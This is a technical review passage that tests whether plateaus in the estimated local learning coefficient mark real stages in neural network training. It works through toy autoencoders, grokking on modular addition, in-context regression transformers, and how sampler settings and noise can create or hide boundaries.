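Changes in the Fisher trace between adjacent checkpoints tracked changes in a component's causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would mean identical rankings). The result held on a separate set of inputs. However, most of the agreement came from a trend shared across the model, which can help show when the network is changing but not which component is responsible.

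The count of constrained directions was more specific to individual components. It tracked causal change across the population of components but did not reflect the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. The formula suggests this is because a direction that is already strongly constrained can add little more to the count. Doubling the effect of a component's output roughly quadruples the curvature, but for a direction with nβμ/γ = 100, this raises its contribution to the estimate only from 0.495 to 0.499. An ablation would show the component becoming much more important while the count barely changed.

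A plateau in the count may not mark the end of a mechanism's development, because the count can level off once a head's weights are constrained, even if the model's reliance on that head keeps growing for thousands of steps. Ji and colleagues compared changes between checkpoints and did not match onsets to plateaus, so their correlations don't show how often this happens at a stage boundary.

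## What happens in small models whose mechanisms are already known?

In a language model, researchers have to work out what an attention head does before they can tell when it formed. Some much smaller networks avoid this difficulty because researchers can read their solutions directly from the weights or derive them by hand. These networks should be the easiest place to check whether plateaus in the estimated LLC fall on either side of a real internal change. But researchers have mostly compared their LLC with the loss, the arrangement of the weights, or accuracy on new data, and rarely with the effects of interventions.

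### Polygons in a toy autoencoder

The toy model of superposition is an autoencoder that has to pass several inputs through a smaller number of hidden units. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that the features overlap. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a different group from the one that studied BERT, analyzed a version with six inputs and two hidden units:

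f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In each example, one input has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. Each column of W gives the position of one input in the two-dimensional hidden space, so six points on a plane show the whole solution.

The researchers proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. The table compares three of them. The 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon differ only in how the network treats the sixth input. In the 6-gon, all six inputs form a hexagon.

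| Solution | Output for the sixth input | Theoretical LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | Always zero | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | Always its average value, 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | Depends on the input, which has its own corner | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

These LLCs come from counting the directions in parameter space that change the loss. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases, and rotating the whole polygon leaves the loss unchanged, so at most 17 directions count. Each contributes one half, which gives 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth column and its bias can also move a little without affecting the output. That removes three more directions from the count and lowers the LLC to 7.

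For a Bayesian learner, the free energy formula predicts a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 600 data points. When Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled from the actual distribution over weights, the switch came between 600 and 700, which supports the theory in the setting it was built for.

Ordinary training took a different route, and the researchers never saw it go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. Their runs moved between variants of the 4-gon, and one observed sequence continued to the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon. They started some runs close to a 4-gon to make such transitions easier to see, and another 400 from samples of the Bayesian distribution at 100 data points.

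The estimated LLC rose whenever the loss dropped, and both were flat in between. On these plateaus, the network was close to one of the known polygons. This directly supports putting stage boundaries at plateaus, because the plateaus correspond to solutions the researchers had identified without the LLC, and the network changed from one solution to another between plateaus.

The evidence for those changes is the arrangement of the weights and the level of the loss. There was no intervention, but we can calculate the effect of one ablation. Setting the sixth bias of a 5⁺-gon to zero turns it into a 5-gon and raises the loss by 1/144, or about 0.0069. If we measured the onset of that bias by ablation, it would therefore coincide with the last step of the staircase.

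The LLC matched the transitions, but this was an easy test because the loss curve already showed the same steps. Changes that are difficult to see in the loss, like most of those in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, are a harder test. Some of the most degenerate 4-gons also had negative LLC estimates, although the estimates were still in the correct order.

The table also contains a change that the LLC could miss. A network that moved from the 5⁺-gon to the 6-gon would cut its loss by 22% and start representing a sixth input, but its LLC would be 8.5 both before and after. Unless the estimate rose or fell temporarily during the move, the boundary rule would treat the two solutions as one plateau.

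Even in this model, the timing of the transitions can depend on how a researcher detects them. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 60 such autoencoders to test whether the change in free energy predicted how long a transition took. He counted a transition wherever the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. The fitted line sloped upward with this method and downward with a cruder one that skipped the smoothing, so he called the experiment inconclusive.

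### Different seeds and different sparsity

An unreviewed 2026 forum post used the same kind of autoencoder to argue that the LLC is a poor guide to circuit formation. The post reports 20 runs with different random seeds at one setting, each checked for a jump in the weight matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the matrix fully uses. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clean plateau followed by a jump, from about 1.81 to 2.00. In those runs, the estimated LLC was higher midway through the jump than at randomly chosen checkpoints.

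This finding has been presented as partial support for the LLC, but random checkpoints are a weak control. The jump comes late in training, so if the estimate drifts upward for any reason, it will usually be higher at that point than at a random checkpoint, with or without a jump. A better control would be the same training step in runs without a jump.

The placement of the boundaries also depends on whether the LLC rises to a new level at the jump or peaks there. If it rises, as in the staircases, the boundaries fall on either side of the change. A peak has zero slope, so the rule would put a boundary in the middle of the change, and a researcher would conclude that development had paused when it was fastest.

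The post's stronger objection comes from varying sparsity, the probability that an input is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps exactly two features and never transitions to superposition, yet the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as it did at the usual sparsity of 0.7. The author concludes that drift mostly reflects general changes during training.

A threefold difference in raw drift is hard to interpret, because the two networks have different losses. An input is active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. At 0.3, the average squared input is about 2.3 times as large and the average product of two inputs is about 5.4 times as large, so we would expect the loss to be more steeply curved. The true LLC doesn't depend on this steepness, but the estimate does when the localization strength γ is large enough. For example, in a quadratic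 direction with nβμ/γ = 0.1, tripling the curvature μ raises the contribution to the estimate from 0.045 to 0.115. This could account for some of the extra drift.

The network at a sparsity of 0.3 still has to learn two features from random weights, which should change the LLC, so it isn't a case where nothing forms. A cleaner control would be a network that has already converged and keeps training without learning anything new.

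Drift doesn't test the plateau rule. A curve that climbs steadily from 2 to 20 drifts a lot but has no internal boundary, while one that climbs only from 2 to 6 has a boundary if it pauses at 4. Evidence against the rule would be plateaus at a sparsity of 0.3 that separate no identifiable changes, or clean jumps at 0.7 without a plateau on either side.

The experiment does count against the looser claim that a large change in the LLC shows by itself that a circuit is forming. It also suggests that the LLC did not detect the emergence of individual features at around step 700, since the measurable effect on the LLC came with the jump in rank, long afterward. The evidence for both events is observational, and the result needs replication because there were only about five clean runs.

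### Modular addition and its ablation measures

Modular addition is a better test because researchers know the mechanism in detail and have ablated it throughout training. The task is to find the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime number P. Networks that learn it often show grokking: they fit the training examples quickly, perform poorly on new ones for a long time, and then improve on them abruptly.

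Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They used P = 113, which gives only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so they could test the network on every pair left out of training.

They found that the network represents a and b as waves with a handful of frequencies. It combines the waves using standard trigonometric identities, so that the score for each possible answer c contains terms of the form

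cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

for each frequency k. Every such term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. One frequency alone separates the answers poorly, since the best wrong answer scores only about 0.0015 less than the right one. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding several widens the gap.

Two of their progress measures are ablations. Restricted loss is the loss when only the important frequencies remain in the output, which shows whether the wave mechanism is good enough on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those frequencies are removed, which shows how far the network still relies on memorization. Together they showed that the wave mechanism forms gradually while test performance is still poor. Test performance improves abruptly later, when the network loses what it memorized.

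A test of the LLC needs an independent date like this one. Accuracy on new examples would be a poor substitute, because it jumps well after the mechanism starts forming.

Several researchers have estimated LLCs for models trained on modular addition, and there are published comparisons with other quantities, but no published study appears to have computed LLCs and these ablation measures on the same training run.

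### What the LLC does during grokking

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) made the first such estimates at a weekend hackathon, reported in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They began with fully trained networks. The estimated LLC grew in proportion to the prime in networks that had learned to generalize, and roughly with the square of the prime in networks trained on random tables of answers, which can only be memorized. The theory predicts this pattern because memorizing more entries constrains more weights. This is a good reason to expect the LLC to fall when a network replaces memorization with a rule.

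A second result from the same project is less helpful for determining when mechanisms form. Networks trained with the largest prime learned between four and seven separate wave circuits, but their LLCs were all within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob regard this as a success, since the LLC is supposed to ignore redundant solutions. But it also means a network could add another working circuit midway through training with little change in the LLC curve, even though ablating that circuit's frequency might show that the network uses it.

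They then estimated the LLC during training, using a sampler modified so that it could not move along the initial gradient, which was meant to stop it from sliding to a lower loss. They report that the estimates closely followed the loss on new examples and reflected when the network began to generalize. A commenter on the post disagreed, saying that nothing in the curve's first five to ten checkpoints marked the point where generalization started. The commenter added that the steeper rise in the LLC there might just reflect the falling training loss.

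Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report clearer results from a much larger experiment in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained a two-layer network with P = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input, from 100 random seeds. Averaged over the seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak before the network generalized, then fell as accuracy on new examples increased.

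Under the boundary rule, the LLC peak would be a stage boundary before the rise in accuracy, so the LLC changed before the network generalized. But if this network developed as the transformer did, its mechanism was also forming before accuracy rose, and the peak could have come before, during or after the mechanism's formation.

The LLC may rise while the network holds both the memorized answers and the new mechanism, and fall once the network starts to discard the memorized answers. If so, the peak would mark the start of this cleanup, and restricted loss would have started to fall well before the peak. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to check by computing the ablation measures at the checkpoints already used for the LLC. Each run would need its own comparison, because the average over 100 seeds blurs together runs that generalize at different steps.

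The same experiment also compares the LLC with the Hessian trace, an ordinary measure of curvature. The estimated trace peaked and fell together with the LLC until the network had generalized, so the LLC had no clear advantage for dating the transition. The two separated only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise.

The theory does not yet explain the fall either. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of both kinds of solution. If K is the number of hidden units, they give

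- memorizing: between ½P(2P − 1) and ½PK
- generalizing: ½K(3P − 1)

With P = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing solution and about 80,900 for the generalizing one. In the experiment, the order was reversed. The likely reason is that the formula for the memorizing solution treats the input layer as frozen, while the one for the generalizing solution lets every weight vary. The generalizing figure is also a generic value, and Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network with fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower one. So the peak and fall have good support from the memorization experiments, but no derivation predicts them for this network.

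### A high correlation can hide a missed date

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compared the LLC with the effective number of features in a network trained on addition modulo 53. They calculated this number using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler components. The effective number of features dropped sharply around epoch 60, when the network began to generalize, while the LLC rose at first and then declined smoothly. The two measures had a correlation of 0.908.

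That correlation is weak evidence about timing. If one quantity declines in a straight line throughout training and another is constant except for an abrupt drop halfway through, their correlation is about 0.87, even though the first does nothing unusual when the second drops. The LLC in this run followed the general trend but did not show when the sharp change happened. Because its decline was smooth, the boundary rule would probably find nothing at epoch 60. The feature count is also observational, so an ablation would still be needed to show which of the two curves is closer to the mechanism.

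The difference from the 100-seed experiment may come from the architecture, the training settings or the sampler. Whatever its cause, it shows that "the LLC tracks grokking" can describe curves with quite different shapes, only some of which would produce a useful boundary.

Lakkapragada trained the largest set of modular-addition networks, 500 in all, of which 168 grokked. He estimated the LLC only before and after grokking, so his data show how much it changed but not when. He found a consistent but weak relationship between the change in free energy and the time the network took to generalize. Because those times varied, a researcher with a full LLC curve and the two ablation losses for each of the 168 runs could check whether the LLC also peaks late in runs where the mechanism forms late.

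Researchers can also intervene during training by changing weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking does not occur without weight decay or some other form of regularization. If the fall in the LLC reflects the removal of memorized answers, turning off weight decay should prevent the fall, and turning it on later should delay it. Cullen and colleagues varied weight decay and the learning rate, and report that the LLC still followed generalization. Higher learning rates went with a lower LLC peak and a shorter delay before the network generalized. But both settings affect all of training, including how fast every weight moves, so these results show only that the fall in the LLC and generalization tend to shift together, not that one causes the other.

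### A solution that appears and then fades

In grokking, a network switches from memorization to a general rule. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how the opposite can happen when a transformer learns linear regression from examples in its context. The task is the same as for Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, except that the hidden vector t comes from a fixed list of M possibilities instead of being new each time.

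Two good strategies are known exactly. Ridge regression fits a vector to the examples and pulls it slightly toward zero, which works for any t. The other strategy uses the list. It compares the examples with every listed vector and averages the vectors, giving each one the weight

exp( −Σ (y − t·x)² / 2σ² )

before normalization, where the sum runs over the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is more accurate on the training tasks and worse on new ones.

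With M between 16 and 128, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then shifted toward memorization. Carroll and colleagues dated the shift by when the loss on new tasks stopped falling and began to rise. They confirmed it by comparing the transformers' predictions throughout training with those of the two ideal strategies. With fewer tasks, the transformers mostly went straight to memorization, and with 362 or more they stayed with ridge regression.

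The proposed explanation is the tradeoff between loss and LLC in the free energy formula. Ridge regression is simpler but less accurate than the memorizing solution, so training should move toward ridge regression first and the memorizing solution later. To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the fully trained models. The LLC of the memorizing solution grew with M and overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the detour first appeared, as it should if the explanation is right. Above M = 32, the memorizing solution's LLC unexpectedly stopped growing, which may mean that the transformers were only partly following the memorizing strategy.

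These estimates help explain which values of M produce a detour. They come only from the end of training, so they can't show whether the LLC changed before, during or after the turn within a run. The independent evidence is behavioral, and two networks can make similar predictions using different internal mechanisms. The researchers suggest using mechanistic interpretability to find out what the transformers compute.

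This form of the tradeoff doesn't cover grokking, where the LLC falls. Carroll and colleagues suggest that smaller terms in the free energy formula, which they had assumed would cancel, could explain the fall. A plateau might therefore precede a rise in the LLC in one model and a fall in another, and the direction alone would not identify the kind of change.

Their runs would make a good test of the boundary rule. If the explanation is right, the LLC curve of a transformer trained on 64 tasks should plateau while the model is closest to ridge regression, then rise as the model starts to memorize. Ablating individual heads at the same checkpoints, and measuring the loss separately on listed and new tasks, would show whether the components that support memorization become important during that rise or were already important before it.

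## How can estimator settings create or hide a boundary?

The estimated LLC curve depends on settings that researchers choose before sampling, mainly the effective inverse temperature nβ, the localization strength γ and the step size η. Changing them can move or remove a plateau, or create one where the true LLC keeps changing. For a quadratic loss, we can calculate the effect of nβ and γ exactly.

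### A soft count of curved directions

Suppose the loss near a checkpoint rises by ½μx² along each of d independent directions, where x is the distance from the checkpoint's weights and μ is the curvature in that direction. The true LLC is d/2 if every μ is positive, however small.

An ideal sampler draws x with probability proportional to exp(−½(nβμ + γ)x²), a bell curve with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average rise in loss is therefore ½μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

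λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

A direction contributes almost ½ to the estimate if its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), ¼ if its curvature equals γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if its curvature is far below. The estimate is thus a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/(nβ). The cutoff is gradual, since a direction's curvature has to grow 81-fold to raise its contribution from 10% to 90% of the maximum.

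| Model | nβ | γ | Cutoff γ/(nβ) | Step size η | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, one-layer language model | 21.7 | 300 | 13.8 | 0.003 | 200 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 200 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression model | 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 5,000 |
| Carroll and colleagues, regression models | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 | 4,000 |

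The one-layer language model's cutoff is three times the two-layer model's, which might explain some of the difference in shape between their early LLC curves.

The cutoffs for Hoogland and colleagues' models may be half as large, because their printed update rule gives the pull toward the checkpoint a strength of γ/2. Lau and colleagues use γ, which is correct for the distribution above. The printed rule can't be an exact copy of the code, since it also lacks the minus sign that would move the chain downhill. But the regression model's settings suggest that the code does halve the pull. Hoogland and colleagues searched over ηnβ/2 and ηγ/4, and the published values of nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3 correspond to round values of these quantities, 0.01 and 0.001. A pull of 0.001 per step is half of what γ = 13.3 should give. Their public code should settle the question. The examples below use the cutoffs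 in the table.

These cutoffs result as much from the low nβ as from the high γ. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, which for the regression model's dataset of about a million samples would make nβ about 75,600 and the cutoff about 0.0002. Hoogland and colleagues found this impractical because a large nβ multiplies the gradient and forces the step size down. The gradient term then outweighs the injected noise, and the chains need larger batches and more steps. They replaced n with the batch size m, which makes nβ equal to m/log m. This gives the language model's 21.7, but it would give about 148 for the regression model, not 66.7. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) also describes other temperatures as more convenient because the sampler behaves better. However, the proof that the estimator is unbiased for large n requires nβ to keep growing with n, so it doesn't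 cover a fixed nβ.

### Moving, making and losing a plateau

Suppose a group of directions has curvature t/1,000 at training step t. The curvature grows steadily, and each direction adds ½ to the true LLC from the first step. With the two-layer language model's cutoff, their estimated contribution reaches its halfway point at step 4,600. Reducing γ from 100 to 10 moves that point to step 460. Plotted against log t, as in the boundary rule, the contribution rises between two flat stretches and so looks like a stage. A researcher could place the middle of this rise in LM2 or LM1 by changing only γ, while an ablation would give the same date either way.

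Settings can also determine whether a plateau appears. Suppose the curvature along each of 100 directions is zero until about step 1,000, when it rises to 1. It stays at 1 until about step 20,000, then rises to 100.

| Cutoff | Estimate between the rises | Estimate after both | What the curve shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 50.0 | One rise, near step 1,000 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 49.5 | Two rises with a plateau between them |
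| 100 | 0.5 | 25.0 | One rise, near step 20,000 |

The true LLC jumps from 0 to 50 at the first rise and then stays constant. Only the middle setting gives a clear boundary between two stages, although the landscape changes twice.

In the language model, LM3 looks the most vulnerable to this effect because its two boundaries are the peak and trough on either side of a fall of only 1.57. With a cutoff of 4.6, the estimate would fall by that much if just 19 directions halved their curvature from 9.2 to 4.6, with no change in the true LLC. With γ ten times smaller, the same change would lower the estimate by only 0.4, and a slight rise elsewhere could erase both boundaries. This doesn't easily explain why some of Wang and colleagues' runs had no LM3, because their settings put the cutoff at 6.7, where the same halving would still lower the estimate by about 1.6.

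In the regression model, curvature fell during part of LR2 while the estimated LLC kept rising, and Hoogland and colleagues argue that the Hessian statistics miss finer changes in degeneracy. But under the formula, the estimate can rise while the Hessian trace falls even in a purely quadratic landscape. If the curvature in one direction falls from 200 to 100 while the curvature in each of 100 others doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the trace falls from 210 to 120. With the regression model's cutoff of 0.2, the estimate rises from about 17 to 25. So the disagreement shows that the estimator weights directions differently from the trace, but not necessarily that it detects flatness beyond second order.

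### Is a cutoff a defect?

A defender of the method could reply that the measure should have a cutoff. The true LLC counts directions with curvatures of 10 and one billionth equally, even though no realistic change to the weights would reveal the second. A Bayesian learner with a finite dataset also has a cutoff, because the data can only constrain directions with enough curvature.

This reply explains well how the curve could be informative without being close to λ. But it also means that a stage boundary is relative to a particular cutoff, and that a different cutoff may give different and equally legitimate stages. The free energy argument for plateaus is also somewhat weaker, because it concerns λ and not a count at a fixed cutoff.

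The estimate also comes to depend on how the weights encode the function, whereas Lau and colleagues prove that the true LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. For example, if two weights u and v affect the model only through their product, and the loss is ½(uv − 1)², the LLC is ½ at every minimum. The curvature across the line of minima is u² + v², which is 2 at u = v = 1 and about 9.1 at u = 3, v = 1/3. With a cutoff of 4.6, the quadratic formula gives estimates of 0.15 and 0.33. Transformers contain many such products, such as those between a head's query and key weights. If training makes one factor larger and the other smaller, the estimated LLC can more than double while the model computes the same function.

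### Steps too large, chains too short

So far the sampler has been ideal. Real SGLD takes steps of finite size, and along a quadratic direction one step multiplies the distance from the checkpoint by 1 − ηa/2, where a = nβμ + γ, and then adds noise of variance η. In the long run the variance settles at

1 / ( a·(1 − ηa/4) )

instead of 1/a. The error is negligible while ηa is small. At ηa = 2 the direction contributes twice as much as it should, and at ηa = 4 the chain diverges, because each step overshoots the minimum by as much as it was trying to correct. With the language model's settings, the contribution doubles at a curvature of about 88 and diverges at about 180, and noise from small batches would probably bring both limits lower. If the sharpest directions keep getting sharper during training, the estimate can therefore rise when an ideal sampler would show a plateau.

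Chains that are too short have the opposite effect, because a chain starts at the checkpoint, where the excess loss is zero, and the noise takes time to spread it out. If we stop after T steps, the chain is still spreading along directions with a well below 1/(ηT). These directions contribute too little, so a short chain acts as additional localization.

For the language model, ηT is 0.2. At the published γ of 100, this makes little difference, because the strong pull also makes the chains settle quickly. But it limits how much reducing γ can help. In the example with curvature t/1,000, reducing γ to 10 moves the halfway point only to about step 740 if the chains still run for 200 steps and every step counts toward the estimate. Removing the localization would move it to about step 370. With γ = 10, the halfway point would reach step 460 only if the chains were much longer.

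The same calculation changes the comparison between the two sets of regression models. Judged by γ/(nβ), the cutoff in Carroll and colleagues' work is about 600 times lower than in Hoogland and colleagues'. But Carroll and colleagues used a very weak pull and small steps, and their chains ended at ηT = 0.2. They discarded the first 2,500 of the 4,000 steps as burn-in. Over the remaining steps, a direction needs a curvature of roughly 0.14 to contribute half its full value, which is close to Hoogland and colleagues' 0.2. Readers therefore need more than γ and nβ to know what a curve measures.

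### Checkpoints that are still on a slope

Sampling midway through training adds another error, because the loss at the checkpoint usually still has a downhill direction. Suppose the loss changes by gx along some direction with gradient g and no curvature. The sampled positions now center on x = −nβg/γ instead of zero, where the loss is lower by nβg²/γ. This changes the estimate by

−(nβg)² / γ

With the language model's settings, that is −4.7g², where g is now the length of the gradient over all such flat directions. If g fell from 1 to 0.3 during training, the estimate would rise by about 4.3, half as much as it rose in LM4, without any change in curvature. The estimate is far more sensitive to the gradient with the regression model's settings, at about −330g². Researchers would have to measure the gradient on the full dataset at each checkpoint to find out whether this effect matters in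 practice. The effect is a particular concern for refined LLCs on data such as code, because training doesn't necessarily bring the gradient on those data to zero.

A larger γ shrinks this error, but it also raises the curvature cutoff and doesn't guarantee a positive estimate. When γ is very large, the slope and curvature terms both shrink in proportion to 1/γ, so the total is positive only if the sum of the curvatures exceeds 2nβg². Reducing nβ is more effective because the slope term depends on the square of nβ.

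On a real loss landscape, a weakly localized chain can escape to a region with much lower loss, which makes the estimate strongly negative. A negative estimate is easy to notice, but if the chain escapes only partway, the estimate may be too low and still positive, which could produce a false dip and two false boundaries.

Hoogland and colleagues base their confidence in estimates away from minima on the earlier autoencoder work, the stability of their own estimates, and the results of Lau and colleagues, who recovered the right values both at constructed minima and at weights found by ordinary training. The autoencoder work is the most direct evidence because it covers estimates throughout training, but on the plateaus those networks were close to known critical points. Lau and colleagues used networks that had finished training, so their test covers small distances from a minimum but not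 checkpoints where the loss is still falling quickly. Stability is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a strong enough pull makes almost any estimate stable by preventing the chain from moving far.

The difficulty varies over a training run, but researchers need to use the same settings throughout, because changing γ between two checkpoints would itself put a step in the curve. Hoogland and colleagues tuned their settings on final checkpoints and then tried them on some earlier ones, where they say the chains are less stable. The least stable checkpoint therefore limits which settings researchers can use for the whole curve.

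### How accurate are the samplers where the answer is known?

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a weakness in Lau and colleagues' test on deep linear networks. The test compared each estimate with the lowest LLC of any minimum of the network, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of the minimum under study. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed minima whose own LLCs they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate possible, in networks of up to 100 million weights. Others were less degenerate, and calculating their LLCs was feasible only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights.

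Each of the five samplers tested had near-zero average error at some step size, but with plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the estimates diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In the larger networks, it also put more pairs of minima in the right order. Order matters more than absolute values for drawing stage boundaries, because a boundary depends on whether the curve is rising or falling. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also favored RMSProp, based on matching the known LLCs of deep linear networks.

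The errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at the less degenerate minima but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. So if a network becomes more degenerate during training, SGLD could exaggerate the fall in its LLC. RMSProp instead overestimated the LLC at the less degenerate minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. Two samplers could therefore give differently shaped curves for the same run, even if each is accurate at some points in it.

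These tests don't validate the settings used to draw stage boundaries, because they don't show how accurate the estimate is when γ is large. Hitchcock and Hoogland used a million data points, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, which gives a cutoff of about 0.000014, roughly 330,000 times lower than the language model's. The networks and their losses are too different for an exact comparison, but the tests show that a sampler can recover the exponent when localization is almost negligible.

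Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima, but in general the LLC can be lower. For ℓ = w₁²w₂⁴, one direction leads away from each line of minima, so this rule would give ½, but the LLC at the origin is ¼.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tracked individual attention heads through the training of a four-layer language model. RMSProp gave consistent curves, but SGLD didn't. The true values weren't known, so this shows that RMSProp was more repeatable but not that it was accurate. When the step size was too large, RMSProp produced obviously invalid numbers, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates, which are much more likely to be mistaken for a stage boundary.

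No general theorem guarantees that the sampler will converge. Proofs that Langevin samplers converge usually assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so even with two layers the gradient eventually grows with the cube of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

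### Choosing settings and redrawing the boundaries

A loss trace is the most direct way to see whether a chain has gone wrong. Hoogland and colleagues plot the running estimate after each sampling step τ, which they update with

λ̂(τ) = [ (τ − 1)·λ̂(τ−1) + nβ·(ℓ(w_τ) − ℓ(w*)) ] / τ

If the trace rises sharply, the steps are too large. If it is still climbing when the chain ends, the chain is too short or its steps are too small. A trace that falls below zero suggests that the chain has moved to a region of lower loss. These checks have to cover checkpoints from the whole training run, especially early ones.

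Acceptance rates can help set the step size. Some Langevin samplers propose each step and then accept or reject it, with a probability that corrects for the error of taking finite steps. SGLD accepts every step, but a researcher can still calculate how often a correcting sampler would have accepted its steps. A rate near zero means the steps are too long, and a rate near one suggests they could be longer. The exact calculation needs the loss on the full dataset, so the rate is only approximate with small batches. The rate also won't reveal an escape, because the correcting sampler would readily accept moves toward lower loss.

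Researchers then sweep over settings and look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes. Carroll and colleagues varied η and nβ on a few runs and checkpoints, and chose η from a flat part of the resulting curves. Hoogland and colleagues recommend making γ as small as possible without letting chains escape, and β as large as possible up to 1/log n. Following this advice pushes the cutoff as low as the sampler allows. They also found that, for the regression model, batch size hardly affected the estimates, and neither did dataset size once it was large enough.

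An estimate that stays flat over a range of η is reassuring about the sampler but gives little evidence about the cutoff. Even with perfect sampling, the estimate depends on γ unless few directions have curvatures near γ/(nβ). If the curvatures are spread evenly on a log scale, the estimate changes by the same amount each time γ falls tenfold, so a sweep over γ has no natural stopping point. Tuning for numerical stability, as Lakkapragada did, doesn't settle which cutoff to use.

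Researchers also shouldn't choose the settings by how well they produce the expected result. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used a similar sampler to estimate how individual training examples affect a model. For one comparison, on a deep linear network, it reports the settings whose estimates agreed best with retraining the model without each example. That shows what the sampler can do at its best. But if researchers chose γ to maximize the agreement between LLC boundaries and ablation-measured onsets, they could no longer use that agreement as evidence.

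A fairer procedure is to use traces to choose acceptable settings before drawing any boundaries, then estimate the whole curve under each setting and apply the same boundary rule. The settings should span at least a tenfold range in γ/(nβ), with chains long enough for the weakest pull. Researchers would report how many settings produce each boundary and the range of steps it covers. Hoogland and colleagues' published sweeps cover estimates at individual checkpoints, not the resulting boundaries, and their list of choices that affect the boundaries omits γ and nβ.

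The computing time would be manageable for a model this small. For the language model's extra seeds, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains than for the main curve, and each run took only about two hours on a TPU, a specialized AI chip. At that rate, nine settings would take around 18 hours, although those with a weak pull would need longer chains.

If a boundary shifts steadily earlier as γ falls in such a sweep, like the rise that moved from step 4,600 to 460, it probably marks when some gradually growing curvature crosses the cutoff. If it stays at the same step over a tenfold range of γ, the landscape changed at several scales at once, so a match with an onset measured by ablation is much harder to dismiss as a product of the settings.

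## How can sampling noise and curve smoothing create or hide a boundary?

The sampler returns a different estimate each time it runs with new random numbers, even when γ, nβ and the step size are fixed. Smoothing the curve removes some of this noise, but it can also remove a real plateau.

| What varies | What the spread measures |
|---|---|
| Chains within one estimate | How far a single chain can be from the average |
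| Repeated estimates of one checkpoint | The sampling error of a point on the curve |
| Training runs with different seeds | Whether the network develops in the same way each time |
| Smoothing and other processing choices | How much the boundaries depend on the researcher |

The large error bars in Hoogland and colleagues' plot of the regression model show the spread over ten chains, but the curve plots their average, which varies less. When the researchers repeated whole estimates with new seeds, the standard deviation was 4.2, averaged over training. If the chains are independent, the standard deviation for a single chain is about √10 times as large, or 13.

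The spread between chains can also understate the error in an estimate, because it leaves out errors that the chains share. The estimator subtracts the same baseline loss ℓ(w*) for every chain and multiplies any error in that baseline by nβ. With the language model's nβ of 21.7, a baseline error of 0.01 shifts every chain's estimate by about 0.2 and leaves the spread between them unchanged.

Chains that all stop too early also share an error. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends checking for this by running longer chains and comparing averages over several stretches near the end. Its toy-model chains run for 100,000 steps, and its language-model chains run for 200.

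*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) compares the estimated LLC before and after grokking, using four chains per estimate. About nine times as much sampling gave the same before-to-after ratios, to within the variation between training seeds. That is a reasonable check for a large change. But training runs can differ a lot from one another, so agreement to within that variation is weak evidence that the sampling noise in a single curve is low enough to date a turning point.

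### How large are the errors compared with the changes?

If two independent estimates each have a standard deviation of σ, their difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ. For the regression model, σ is 4.2, so the standard deviation of a difference is about 5.9. The estimated LLC falls by 12.3 in LR3, which is 2.1 of these standard deviations, and by 44.1 in LR4, which is 7.4. It then rises by 3.56 in LR5, which is only 0.6 standard deviations.

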